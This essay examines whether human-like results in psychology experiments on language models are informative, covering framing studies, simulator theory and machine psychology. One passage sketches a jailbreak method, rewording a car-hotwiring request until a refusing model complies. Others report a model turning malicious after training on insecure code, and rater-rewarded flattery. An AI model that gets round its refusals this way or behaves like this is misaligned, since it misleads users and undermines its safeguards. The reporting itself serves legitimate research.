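# Are human-like results in language models informative, or just what accurate imitation predicts?

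## How psychology experiments are run on language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text and uses those predictions to write. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such networks. In the past few years, psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on these systems that were originally designed for people, including gambles, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas and staged group pressure. The models' answers often show the same pattern as people's answers, which is called a human-like result.

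Researchers disagree about how informative human-like results are. Some think that these results were bound to appear because the models learned by imitating human writing, and that the points where the imitation fails deserve more study. Others think the results can still reveal something about the model, people or the human mind.

### From next-word prediction to a chatbot

Mainstream models are trained on trillions of words, while a typical twelve-year-old has heard at most 100 million, according to Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026). Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token the writer actually used. The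 penalty is about 0.7 if p was 50 percent and about 4.6 if p was 1 percent. An algorithm traces the penalty back through the network and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced it. Repeating this over the whole body of text produces a base model.

To generate text, the network picks a token based on its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the network always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt (the text a user supplies) gives nearly the same answer every time. At one, it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so answers vary from run to run.

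A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a survey question, it may produce an answer or another question, since surveys usually contain several. Post-training makes the model reliably answer. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) list the main kinds of training that follow next-word prediction: practice on instructions, adjustment towards answers that human raters prefer, and training in mathematical reasoning. Models trained heavily in mathematical reasoning usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, and are called reasoning models. Ge and colleagues call the rest conversational models.

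*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) treats a language model as a simulator, a system that can continue text in the manner of many different speakers. The speaker it portrays in a given text is a character, and the character can change while the network stays the same. Lin describes an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4 to play an adult from the United States or from South Korea and then gave it a personality test. The two sets of answers differed in roughly the way that Americans and Koreans differ. The older GPT-3.5 produced no meaningful pattern. The helpful assistant in ChatGPT is also a character, the one that post-training makes the default. So a finding that "the model is agreeable" may describe only this assistant, since the same network could portray a disagreeable person on request.

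### The disease outbreak problem from start to finish

A much-copied problem about a disease outbreak shows the procedure. Tversky and Kahneman published it in 1981 in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, with students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia as respondents. Everyone read about an unusual disease that threatened to kill 600 people and two programs to combat it. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 read that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

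Saving 200 out of 600 people is the same as letting 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice, worded differently. Yet 72 percent of the first group took the sure option, compared with 22 percent of the second. Psychologists call this difference a framing effect.

Tversky and Kahneman explained it with prospect theory, their account of how people weigh risks. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and each further unit counts for less than the one before. Write v(x) for the subjective value of an outcome x. Saving 200 people then has more than a third of the value of saving 600, or v(200) > ⅓ v(600), and the sure option wins. On the side of losses the same flattening works the other way: 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, and the gamble wins. (The full theory also replaces the probabilities with "decision weights", which is a refinement the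 example can do without.)

In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models a problem very similar to this one, in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. They mainly wanted to know whether extra information about the options weakens the framing effect, but they also ran the standard experiment, which leaves that information out.

The prompt starts with a standing instruction telling the model that it is a participant in a decision-making study, will see one scenario with two options, and must reply with a single letter, A or B. In the scenario that follows, a community faces an outbreak that will affect 600 people, and the participant has to pick a response program. In the gain wording, the sure option saves 200 people and the gamble has a 1-in-3 chance of saving all 600. In the loss wording, 400 people die under the sure option and the gamble has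 a 1-in-3 chance that nobody dies.

Chandramouli and Gernand sent each version 30 times at a temperature of one, each time in a new conversation. They did this because the network continues all the text in a conversation, including its own earlier replies. A model that had already answered the "saved" version would have that answer in its input when it received the "die" version. The human experiment avoids this problem by using separate groups of students. The program also shuffled the order of the options, which was sensible because Ge and colleagues found that this order strongly influenced conversational models.

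To score the replies, the researchers use the order of the options in each run to translate each letter back into "sure option" or "gamble". They then subtract the percentage of sure choices under loss wording from the percentage under gain wording. Both options save 200 people on average, so no single reply is right or wrong, and only the difference between the two wordings is informative.

One scenario could easily mislead, so Chandramouli and Gernand repeated the exercise with a storm, a wildfire and a threatened reserve fund, each in both wordings, for a total of 120 replies per wording from each model.

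| Respondents | Sure option, gain wording (%) | Sure option, loss wording (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 84 | 5 | 79 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 98 | 28 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 100 | 38 | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 83 | 23 | 60 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 100 | 59 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 97 | 70 | 27 |
| Students, Tversky and Kahneman | 72 | 22 | 50 |

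The model rows come from Chandramouli and Gernand, who computed the gaps before rounding. All six models answered without written reasoning. Each percentage is based on 120 replies from one network, which is different from replies from 120 people. The 95 percent interval around GPT-4.1's gap, 52 to 70 points, mainly reflects how much the gap would vary if the same prompts were sent again. It does not measure how GPT-4.1 would respond to a fifth scenario.

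Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, set up an early version of the experiment differently. They ended the prompt with the words "Answer: Option", so that the next token GPT-3 produced would be its choice. They calculated their percentages from 704 variants of the problem, with different numbers of people at risk and different fractions saved, rather than by repeating a single text. In the variants where the sure option saved fewer than half, which include the original numbers, GPT-3 took the gamble 11 percent of the time in the "save" wording and 60 percent in the "die" wording. The way a prompt presents the task can greatly change the result. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, measured almost no framing effect in one OpenAI model until the prompt described the task as a framing study.

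The range of permitted answers shapes the score as well. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for advice on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims. One prompt might give an 80 percent chance of success and its twin a 20 percent chance of not succeeding. The models could reply yes, no or uncertain. The advice differed between the twins in 32 percent of cases, but it flipped outright between yes and no in fewer than 1 percent; nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain". A forced choice between A and B has no room for that sort of movement. (The tasks differ in other ways too, so the two sets of percentages don't belong on one scale.)

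The last step is to compare the models with people, which is easy to do badly. The simplest method is to set the models' figures beside published ones, as in the table above, but the student row there covers one outbreak scenario tested in 1981, while the model rows average over four scenarios. Chandramouli and Gernand also recruited 198 students, but each student saw the two gain scenarios before the two loss scenarios, so wording, topic and order all changed together. Students who read little or no extra information showed a gap of 19 points, and the researchers sensibly decline to compare its size with the models' gaps.

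Ge and colleagues came closer to a matched test by giving 360 Americans and 20 language models the same money gambles, in the same variations. For each variation, they compared the share of people who chose an option with the share of a model's ten replies that gave the same option. Among the leading models, the best correlation with people's choices was only 0.42. The conversational models reacted more strongly to gain and loss wording than the people did.

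A model's fidelity is how closely its answers match people's, and it has at least three parts: the direction of an effect, its size, and the spread of individual answers. GPT-4.1 in the table gets the direction right, with a somewhat larger gap than the one from 1981. The spread of its answers looks quite unlike a human group's. With the gain wording, it chose the sure option all 120 times, while more than a quarter of Tversky and Kahneman's students chose the gamble.

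### What the experiments are for

Researchers can use the same data for quite different purposes. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (Ong, 2024) sorts the research by the kind of conclusion it draws, and its title names the three kinds.

"Silicon sampling" means using a model to predict how people will respond. Suppose a health agency wants to know whether the public will react differently to a leaflet that mentions deaths than to one that mentions lives saved. It could show both leaflets to a language model in place of human participants. The model's responses must match the public's for leaflets that nobody has yet tested on people, because the agency could use existing results if the leaflets had already been tested. How the network produces its responses doesn't matter to the agency as long as the forecasts are accurate.

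A psychologist who treats the model as a "computational model" wants to explain the human mind, so the model's internal workings matter a great deal. Sutton's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* describes researchers at the University of Michigan who use parallels between models and people to study language and reasoning. For the outbreak problem, the argument would be roughly that if a network that has learned only from text shows a framing effect, then learning from text is enough to produce one, and the effect by itself doesn't prove that whoever shows it has feelings about loss. Ong calls this kind of reasoning an existence proof and notes that a success shows that certain conditions are sufficient, but a failure doesn't show that something essential is missing, because the next model may succeed under the same conditions.

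Even when a language model reproduces a human effect, people may not produce it in the same way. Nautilus compares this to a digital and an analog clock, which predict each other's displays perfectly but have almost nothing in common inside. It would be a mistake to infer from the digital clock's display that it runs on gears.

"GPT-ology" is the study of the models for their own sake. The test questions may come from people, but researchers don't have to compare the models' answers with human ones. For example, if an assistant's advice about an operation depends on whether the patient's question mentions success or failure, the patient, the hospital and the developer have reason to care, whether or not a human doctor would be swayed in the same way.

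A result can therefore be worthless for one purpose and valuable for another. One example is recall, where a model reproduces the published outcome of a known experiment because its training text included accounts of it. The outbreak problem is an obvious candidate. When Chandramouli and Gernand let the models read more about the options, the gap shrank in most cases, and for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o almost all of the remaining gap came from the "die" wording of the outbreak problem. They suggest two possible causes, a familiar pattern from the training text or the explicit mention of deaths, but tested neither. If recall is the cause, the agency with the leaflets has learned nothing about how people will respond to a new text, and the psychologist has learned nothing about why people fall for framing. The developer has still learned that the model behaves unusually on problems that resemble a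 famous one, which is useful.

The leading reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested chose between gambles almost exactly as a calculation of average payoffs would predict, with correlations between 0.86 and 1, compared with 0.14 for the human participants. Such models are unsuitable for forecasting how people gamble, though they are probably a good place to start for help with picking the better bet.

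## The argument that human-like results were bound to appear

One response to results like these is that they were to be expected. People wrote the text that the networks learned from, and wording sways people, so it would be odd if it didn't sway the networks' answers too. Roger Dearnaley, an independent AI alignment researcher and former AI engineer, made this argument more bluntly than most in a comment on *Studying The Alien Mind* (Feuillade-Montixi, 2023), which proposed investigating language models through their behavior, much as biologists investigate animals. If a great many psychological studies of the characters a model portrays eventually showed that they had a lot in common with people, Dearnaley wrote, his reaction would be "big deal, what a waste, that was obviously going to happen", as long as the imitation was accurate enough. He would rather study where the imitation fails.

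### The photograph and the doll

Dearnaley's comment rests on the difference between a network and the characters in its text. He wouldn't call the network a mind, even an alien one, because the word suggests something that has goals and acts on its surroundings to reach them. The closest thing the network has to a goal is predicting the next token, and it doesn't act on the world to make that token easier to predict. Each character, by contrast, is an imitation of a human writer, a group of writers and editors, or a fictional person a writer imagined, and the same prompt can produce a different character on each run.

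This is why he found it strange to warn people against anthropomorphizing the characters. He compared it to calling a photograph anthropomorphic, when the point of photography is to make human shapes. The picture may be blurred in ways that may be worth studying. He also compared the characters to an animatronic doll, a deliberate but imperfect copy of a person. The doll is the better comparison in one respect, because it moves and talks but has nothing like a human body inside.

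Dearnaley called the result "a simulation but not an emulation". An emulation of a person would produce the behavior by copying the workings of the brain, while a simulation only has to get the behavior right, by any calculation. Where the simulation is accurate, the characters make human mistakes, since those are part of what it copies, but where it is inaccurate, the mistakes tend to look unlike anything a person would do. For instance, a network that has learned that A is B may fail to conclude that B is A, and then every character it portrays will have the same gap. On this view, a framing effect is a sign that the simulation is working properly, however irrational the answers are.

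### Simulators and role play

Dearnaley was applying simulator theory, which goes back to *Simulators*, a post that the pseudonymous writer Janus published in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Janus was writing about base models such as GPT-3. The theory treats the trained network as something like the laws of physics, and the characters as things that happen under those laws. The network doesn't favor any character, and it will continue a story to its hero's death if the earlier text makes that likely. Whatever is human about the characters comes from the training text. Dearnaley often illustrates this with a network that Google DeepMind trained on decades of weather records. It produces storms, which don't have goals or lie as characters learned from human text can.

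In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds brought a related idea to a wider scientific readership with *Role Play with Large Language Models*, published in *Nature*. They suggest describing a chatbot as playing a part, so that one can use ordinary psychological words about the part without claiming that they apply to the network. Their best example is Twenty Questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of one, but the network works only from the text so far. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, the network generates an object that fits the earlier replies, and it may generate a different one if the user reruns that turn.

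Dearnaley's follow-up post, *Goodbye, Shoggoth*, from January 2024, makes the same point about personality. A character starts as a vague sketch, and the details fill in as the text grows. If the model generates the text again from the same point, they fill in differently. This is a concern for personality questionnaires. They normally measure something that existed before the test began, but a questionnaire given to a character may create part of what it measures.

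The post grew out of the exchange with Feuillade-Montixi. Its title refers to a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, which AI researchers half-jokingly use to represent the network behind the polite assistant. Dearnaley replaced the monster with a theater. The base model is an inanimate stage that produces animatronic dolls to continue whatever play the prompt begins. They are dolls rather than actors because they flirt, scheme and blunder like people but then lose track of the plot. The puppeteer, which Feuillade-Montixi contributed, represents the post-training that makes the stage produce one doll, the helpful assistant.

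By 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had published a version of the theory, which it calls the persona selection model. Anthropic recommends reasoning about an assistant's psychology in human terms, but leaves open whether anything outside the assistant character might have aims of its own.

### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, Dearnaley's argument runs as follows.

1. Training pushes the network to predict text that people wrote.
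2. Predicting a writer well means reproducing the writer's errors and habits.
3. Psychological phenomena, such as framing effects, are errors and habits of this sort.
4. An accurate imitation of people will therefore show them.
5. Finding them therefore teaches researchers little.

The training penalty, −log p, gives good grounds for thinking that a network will pick up errors along with everything else. Imagine a large body of text in which writers face the outbreak problem in its gain wording, and 72 percent of them choose the sure option, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did. If the network gives the sure option a probability of q, its average penalty is

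−0.72 log q − 0.28 log(1 − q).

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.59, when q is exactly 0.72. A network that treated the two options as equivalent and gave each 50 percent would score 0.69, and one that put 99 percent on the majority answer would score 1.30. With the loss wording, 22 percent of writers take the sure option, so the best value of q drops to 0.22. The network therefore gets its lowest penalty by showing a framing effect of exactly the human size, and it gains nothing by treating the two wordings as the same choice.

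The calculation depends on two assumptions, either of which could be wrong: that the training text contains choices of this kind, and that nothing after base training changes the predictions.

### What post-training changes

All six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment are assistants, so they also went through post-training. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, point out that post-training often makes it false to say that a model has learned only to predict the next token, though prediction still accounts for the vast majority of the data and computing power used in training. Willison (2025) quotes Colin Fraser, who puts it more sharply, saying that the network writes whatever is "statistically likely to please The Raters".

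Raters can favor behavior that is also common among people. For example, an assistant might agree with a user's mistaken opinion, as people often do. This might look like conformity that the network copied from its training text. But the network might equally have learned to agree because raters rewarded it, and then the resemblance to people has a different origin from the one in Dearnaley's argument.

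Dearnaley came to see part of this problem himself. At first he described post-training as a change in which characters are likely to appear. By the end of the exchange he had accepted that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs score well, can act as an optimizer with faults of its own, and he named flattery as one of them. In March 2026 Dearnaley restated the theory in terms of a probability,

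P(behavior | training text, post-training, prompt),

where each item after the bar revises the estimate that the previous one left behind. He is less sure that reinforcement learning fits this scheme.

The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested are even harder to reconcile with the view that human-like results are inevitable. They too began as predictors of human text, yet the leading ones choose between gambles almost exactly by average payoff. Dearnaley's condition that the replica must be accurate enough covers this case, since a network that has learned through later training to calculate payoffs is no longer a good replica of a human gambler. But the condition makes the claim much weaker, because human-like results are then bound to appear only in models whose later training has left the imitation intact. Researchers usually find out which models those are by running the experiment.

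### Errors in the text and errors in the output

In a small experiment reported in the forum post *I was wrong, simulator theory is real*, a model that had answered earlier questions wrongly was more likely to get the next one wrong too, and the effect was stronger when it was prompted to match the correctness of its earlier answers. One would expect this from a network imitating someone who gets things wrong. The theory could have failed this test, since the writer's first analysis, which had a bug, showed no such effect, and the writer called that result "a real nail in the coffin" of simulator theory. In the later discussion, however, the writer conceded that several explanations without any simulated character would also fit the corrected data.

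Models don't reproduce every human error in their training data. The internet is full of typing errors, yet models hardly ever misspell a word. Dearnaley attributes this largely to how software picks tokens. The token that would begin a misspelling is nearly always improbable, and the software normally discards the least likely tokens before it chooses. Post-training also tends to suppress rare behavior. A human error can therefore be present in the network's probabilities but absent from its output. A slip that one writer in a hundred makes may never appear, but an error that most people make in a given situation will appear easily, and framing effects are common enough to appear too.

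Uncertainty about who is writing can also remove individual quirks from a model's output, so even a perfect predictor of a mixed group can imitate any one member poorly. In an example from the discussion around *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?*, a question could have come from a scientist, a doctor or a poet. The scientist would answer A or B, the doctor A or C, and the poet A or D. If the three are equally likely and each picks evenly between two answers, A has a probability of one half, and B, C and D have one sixth each. At a temperature of zero, the network answers A every time, which none of the three would do.

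### Phenomena that leave little trace in text

Some of what psychologists study barely shows up in writing. In the Stroop task, people take longer to name the color of the ink when the word names another color, such as "red" printed in blue. The delay is a fraction of a second, and a written answer doesn't show it. A network can learn from textbooks that the delay exists, but imitating ordinary writing wouldn't make the network any slower. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect results of this kind. If a model did show something similar, such as more mistakes on the mismatched words, it would be hard to argue that the result was bound to appear.

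What people write about themselves can also differ from what they do. Someone who goes along with a group's wrong answer in a conformity experiment may later describe themselves as independent-minded. A network that learns from both such descriptions and transcripts of the sessions could then appear independent on a questionnaire but conformist in a staged group test, and both results could be faithful imitations of the text it learned from.

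The framing effect in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment was a difference between two groups of students, so no single student displayed it. For a network to learn it from ordinary writing, cautious choices would have to follow talk of lives saved more often than they follow talk of deaths, across many texts whose writers didn't know they were part of a pattern. That seems plausible. But the network could also be recalling accounts of the experiment itself, in which case the result was still bound to appear, but for a much less interesting reason than the one Dearnaley gives.

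### Whether anyone predicted the results

An accurate imitation of people shows human patterns by definition. Dearnaley calls the basic idea of simulator theory "nearly tautological", though he thinks it has far-reaching consequences, as evolution does. But a given model may not be accurate on the behavior being studied, as GPT-3.5 wasn't when it played Americans and Koreans. All six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested showed a framing effect in the human direction, as Dearnaley's argument predicts. But the argument doesn't predict the size of the effect, or explain why Llama 4 Maverick's was almost three times as large as Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

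Once a result is known, anyone can fit it to the argument, by taking human-like answers as evidence of a good copy and any other answers as evidence of a flaw in it. To say that a result was "obviously" going to appear, the argument's supporters need predictions that somebody made beforehand. Jones and Steinhardt came close to making one for framing. They looked for the effect because they knew that people show it, and they found it. The argument is strongest when the training text consists of the same behavior that researchers are testing for, which is why critics have used it against Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.

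The record of prediction is less consistent for other results. In February 2025 Owain Evans and his team reported that they had trained an assistant on code with hidden security holes that nobody had asked for. When asked unrelated questions, such as whom it would invite to dinner, the assistant sometimes gave malicious answers, including a guest list of leading Nazis. A year later, Dearnaley argued that simulator theory explains the result, because the training favored characters who would sabotage a user's code without being asked, and internet trolls are among the likelier candidates. Yet the result had surprised the team and most of the colleagues they polled before publishing.

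Dearnaley admits that nobody working from simulator theory ran the experiment first, though they could have done so at least a year earlier. He does point to his earlier warning that reinforcement learning would bring out a wide range of manipulative human behavior if such behavior scored well. This was a real prediction, and it got the general direction right. But it concerned a different training method, and a warning about deceit is far from a forecast that a model trained on bad code would choose Nazis as dinner guests.

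### "Just a next-token predictor"

Dearnaley's argument is easy to confuse with a cruder one, that a next-token predictor is too simple to think. Hussain and colleagues rebut the cruder argument. They call it "Justaism", a label from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, because its supporters say that a model is "just" this or that and often fail to name the ability it lacks. Their main reply parodies this reasoning by saying that humans are "just next-child producers", since evolution favored whatever left more descendants. A simple training aim can still produce a complicated system. They add that several prominent theories treat prediction as a basic aim of the brain, so anyone who thinks that prediction rules out thought should also doubt that people think.

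Most of this does not count against Dearnaley's argument. In *Goodbye, Shoggoth*, he accepts that the network has detailed models of the world and a fair grasp of what different people in a story know and believe. His argument depends on such abilities, because a network without them would replicate people poorly. Hussain and colleagues give him another reason to expect human-like results. People had motives when they wrote, so a network that models those motives will predict their text better.

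The disagreement is about what such results show. Hussain and colleagues treat evidence of human-like cognition in a model as evidence of cognition. Dearnaley thinks a human-like answer shows that the character is a good likeness, and that the machinery producing it uses far fewer resources than a brain and works differently. Human-like answers cannot settle that claim about mechanism, however many there are.

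The rebuttal has some bearing on Dearnaley's refusal to call the network a mind. He argues that developers train a base model only on text that already exists, so it can't make the next token easier to predict by changing anything, and nothing in the training teaches it to try. Hussain and colleagues argue that a network can acquire intermediate aims because they help with prediction, and they cite experiments in which networks appear to have done so. This doesn't refute Dearnaley, because such an aim might be only a small calculation inside the network, with no bearing on the outside world. But it does mean that he can't establish his point from the training objective alone.

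The five steps don't depend on that point, since they concern what the network predicts and would hold equally well if it had a mind. Feuillade-Montixi thought it was too early to say whether there is only a stage with actors on it or also somebody behind them pulling the strings.

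## The case for studying the model itself

Feuillade-Montixi, whose proposal prompted Dearnaley's comment, wanted to know why a model behaves quite differently from one context to the next. He wasn't trying to collect human-like results, and he thought tests copied from human psychology were often a poor way to answer his question.

### Experiments that suit the species

His comparison was with research on animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal describes how scientists once declared humans better at recognizing faces than any other primate, after testing the other primates mostly on human faces. De Waal asked a pioneer of the field why nobody had tried other faces. The pioneer replied that human faces differ so strikingly that a primate that couldn't tell them apart would surely fail with its own kind too. In fact, other primates are very good at recognizing each other.

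Feuillade-Montixi sees a similar mistake in an Anthropic study that asked a model directly whether it would say various statements. The researchers found that post-training had made the model more likely to support gun rights, lean liberal and subscribe to Buddhism. He objects that the form of a question affects which answer the network predicts, and that the answers describe only one of its possible characters. The blogger Nostalgebraist made a related complaint about OpenAI's early tests of GPT-3, a base model, comparing them to reporting the IQ of a superintelligent alien that took the test blackout drunk while playing eight games of chess at once.

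An experiment designed for language models would start from the fact that they predict text. The researcher changes the text that the model receives and observes which characters and habits appear. Because a conversation with a model is only text, the researcher can also return to any point in it, change a phrase, and let the model continue as though the first continuation had never happened. This is impossible in experiments on animals or people; a human participant, for example, would remember the first run.

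Feuillade-Montixi gives the example of a chat model that normally refuses to help with crimes. A researcher asks it how to hotwire a car and rewrites the request until the model answers. The researcher then changes parts of the successful prompt, perhaps by moving the scene somewhere else, making the writer sound calmer, or shortening the text. A single session may reveal patterns, such as realistic emergencies working best, which a larger experiment can then test. He sees this exploration as the counterpart of field research, such as Jane Goodall's years among wild chimpanzees, when she discovered that they use tools.

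Changing one line of the text given to a model can show what its behavior depends on. *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment that Banaji, a Harvard psychologist who helped coin the term "implicit bias", ran with Steven Lehr and Mary Cipperman. They asked GPT, Gemini and Claude to match the names of two models with pleasant or unpleasant words. Each model gave words like "peace" and "love" to its own name, its developer or its developer's chief executive, and words like "war" and "hate" to a competitor. But the preference disappeared when the team sent the same task through the interface that programmers use, which lacked a line in the web versions identifying the model. When the team added the line, the preference came back. When they told a model that it was one of its rivals, it favored the rival.

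If the team had stopped after the first step, they would have had one more human-like result, which Dearnaley could have dismissed because people also like their own names and employers. The later steps showed that the preference follows whatever name the prompt supplies. It would be hard to infer this fact about how these systems work from knowing that people wrote the training text.

Developers can also save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and give each copy the same test to see when a behavior first appears. They can train two networks that differ only in whether the training text included certain examples. Developmental psychologists can follow a child for years, but they can't raise the same child again under different conditions. Outsiders usually don't have a commercial model's checkpoints or training text, however, and Feuillade-Montixi warns that a company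 may change the model behind its interface without telling anyone, so even repeating an experiment can fail.

### "Which humans, and in what context?"

In his reply, Feuillade-Montixi conceded Dearnaley's main point, that one can expect human-like behavior from a faithful enough replica. He then asked, "Which humans, and in what context?" The training text comes from a vast number of writers, including cautious doctors, gamblers and internet trolls. Knowing that the network imitates people doesn't tell us which of them it will imitate for a given prompt. He wrote that nobody had much idea which characters a model portrays when, or why, and that this seemed to become less clear as models got larger.

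For chat models, the answer depends heavily on the obscure rewards of post-training, which he wanted to study. The human-like answers would be evidence about the training that selects them, much as an animal's habits are evidence about the conditions in which its species evolved.

He also questioned Dearnaley's inference that a network has no mind because it can play many characters. People behave differently with their families than in front of an audience, and we still think each of them has one mind. Dearnaley answered that a network can run several characters at once and have them argue, or try to kill each other. But he admitted that, as a spare-time novelist, he can do much the same in his head. So the number of characters doesn't show whether there is a mind behind them.

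Another of Feuillade-Montixi's examples seems stronger to me than the analogy with families, because it concerns something that no imitated writer would do. 

Unusual prompts can push a model out of any recognizable role and make it output passages from its training text. It makes more sense to describe this as a fact about the network than as a character's behavior.

By the end of the exchange, the two nearly agreed. Feuillade-Montixi replaced the word "mind" with "cognition" and admitted that he had generalized from chat models, since a puppeteer made little sense for a base model. Dearnaley had accepted the puppeteer for models trained by reinforcement learning. Whether or not a model has a puppeteer, researchers can run the same experiment, varying the context or the training and observing which character appears. Dearnaley's "what a waste" therefore has little force against such experiments,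 but much more against a study that gives a model one standard human test and reports that the model reacted as people do.

### Machine psychology

*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) turned similar ideas into a research program. Researchers use a model's behavior to work out what produces the performance that benchmarks measure, so that they can predict how the model will handle new tasks and where it will fail.

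The standard reasoning is that if the model has some ability or internal representation X, it should show behavior Y, and otherwise behavior Z. Seeing Y supports X only if nothing else would have produced Y, so experimental psychologists put much of their effort into control conditions. The absence of Y is also weak evidence that the model lacks X. People make mistakes in easy sums that they know how to do, and a model may fail a task because of an unhelpful prompt.

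Hagendorff and colleagues are wary of the quickest method, asking the model about itself. Its answers about personality, morality or mental disorders change with the prompt, so the researchers recommend treating the resulting scores as properties of a particular model under a particular prompt. The same caution applies to experiments that treat chatbots as therapy clients. The researchers also criticize the many studies that use published test materials word for word, since the model may have read them, and studies that rely on a handful of prompts.

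Researchers who argue for studying a model's behavior do so partly because it is convenient. Anyone can send prompts to a commercial model, but only its developer can inspect the inside. These researchers also argue that behavior is what users encounter, and that knowledge of a network's internal workings is usually too limited to predict complicated behavior in the largest models. They see studying behavior and studying internal workings as complementary.

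Behavioral experiments have already traced one ability to the training data, the sort of finding Feuillade-Montixi was asking for. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to the network's internal numbers. Hagendorff and colleagues cite work that links this ability to training data that has many rare categories and in which items come in clusters rather than evenly spread out. Saying that people do it too would have been a poor explanation, because it doesn't identify which features of human text matter.

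The most debatable part of the program is its vocabulary. Hagendorff and colleagues defend "thick descriptions", which apply psychological terms such as intuition or reasoning to a model even when nobody can point to a corresponding part of the network. They note that psychologists also explain people's behavior with mental terms that don't correspond to specific sets of neurons. This defense is reasonable as long as the terms help to predict something. Dearnaley could accept it for the characters, but he would want to see a term that remains predictive when the character changes, and a single test of the default assistant can't show that.

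### Biases in systems that people use

There is also a practical argument, which applies even if Dearnaley is right about the origins of human-like results. Banks and financial firms are building language models into customer service, advice and risk assessment. A client who follows bad advice loses the same amount of money whether the model learned the error from human text or from raters.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) measured such errors in twelve models in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They tested a large model, a smaller one and an older one from each of four families (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama). They asked every model sixteen questions from human experiments, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability.

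One preference question has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and a coin toss for another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a coin toss that may lose you $1,000. In both parts, you choose between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first part and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues counted that combination as human-like and two safe choices as rational. They put every other combination, including two gambles, in a third category. This is unfair to someone who consistently prefers risk, but few of the large models' answers fell into that category.

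| Large model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Across all three models in each family, Bini and colleagues found that Gemini's answers to preference questions were 22.9 percentage points less likely to be rational than ChatGPT's. On belief questions, Llama's answers were 25 points less likely to be rational than ChatGPT's. A firm choosing between suppliers would want to know about these differences, and it could not predict them from the general claim that models imitate people.

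Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to preference questions but more correct answers to belief questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. If models were only becoming better copies of people, one would expect human errors to become more common on both kinds of question. Bini and colleagues suspect two causes, neither of which they tested. Training on human ratings may have made the models' preferences more human-like, and more data and computing power may have helped them find the correct probabilities.

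All twelve models date from 2023 and 2024, and the trend in preferences has not held in some later models, such as the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested. Other biases have been more persistent. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, people, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 all gave higher ratings of guilt when the incriminating evidence came last rather than first, though the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2.

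Some of the most useful results in the working paper came from attempts to correct the biases. Asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by only 4.3 points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions. When the researchers added a summary of prospect theory and an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20 on the three questions most closely related to the theory. Bini and colleagues blame too much information. It's also possible that reading about how people gamble makes the model more likely to repeat the choices described. Either way, a bank that warned its assistant about human biases this way could make the advice worse.

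Something similar happened in a forecasting task. Given a chart of a random series, the large models predicted the next value quite well. When the researchers also gave them the equation behind the series, the models began to overestimate how strongly each value carries over to the next. People in the original experiment made the same error with or without the equation. The models' bias therefore resembled the human one but had a different trigger, and only an experiment that varied the instructions could have shown this.

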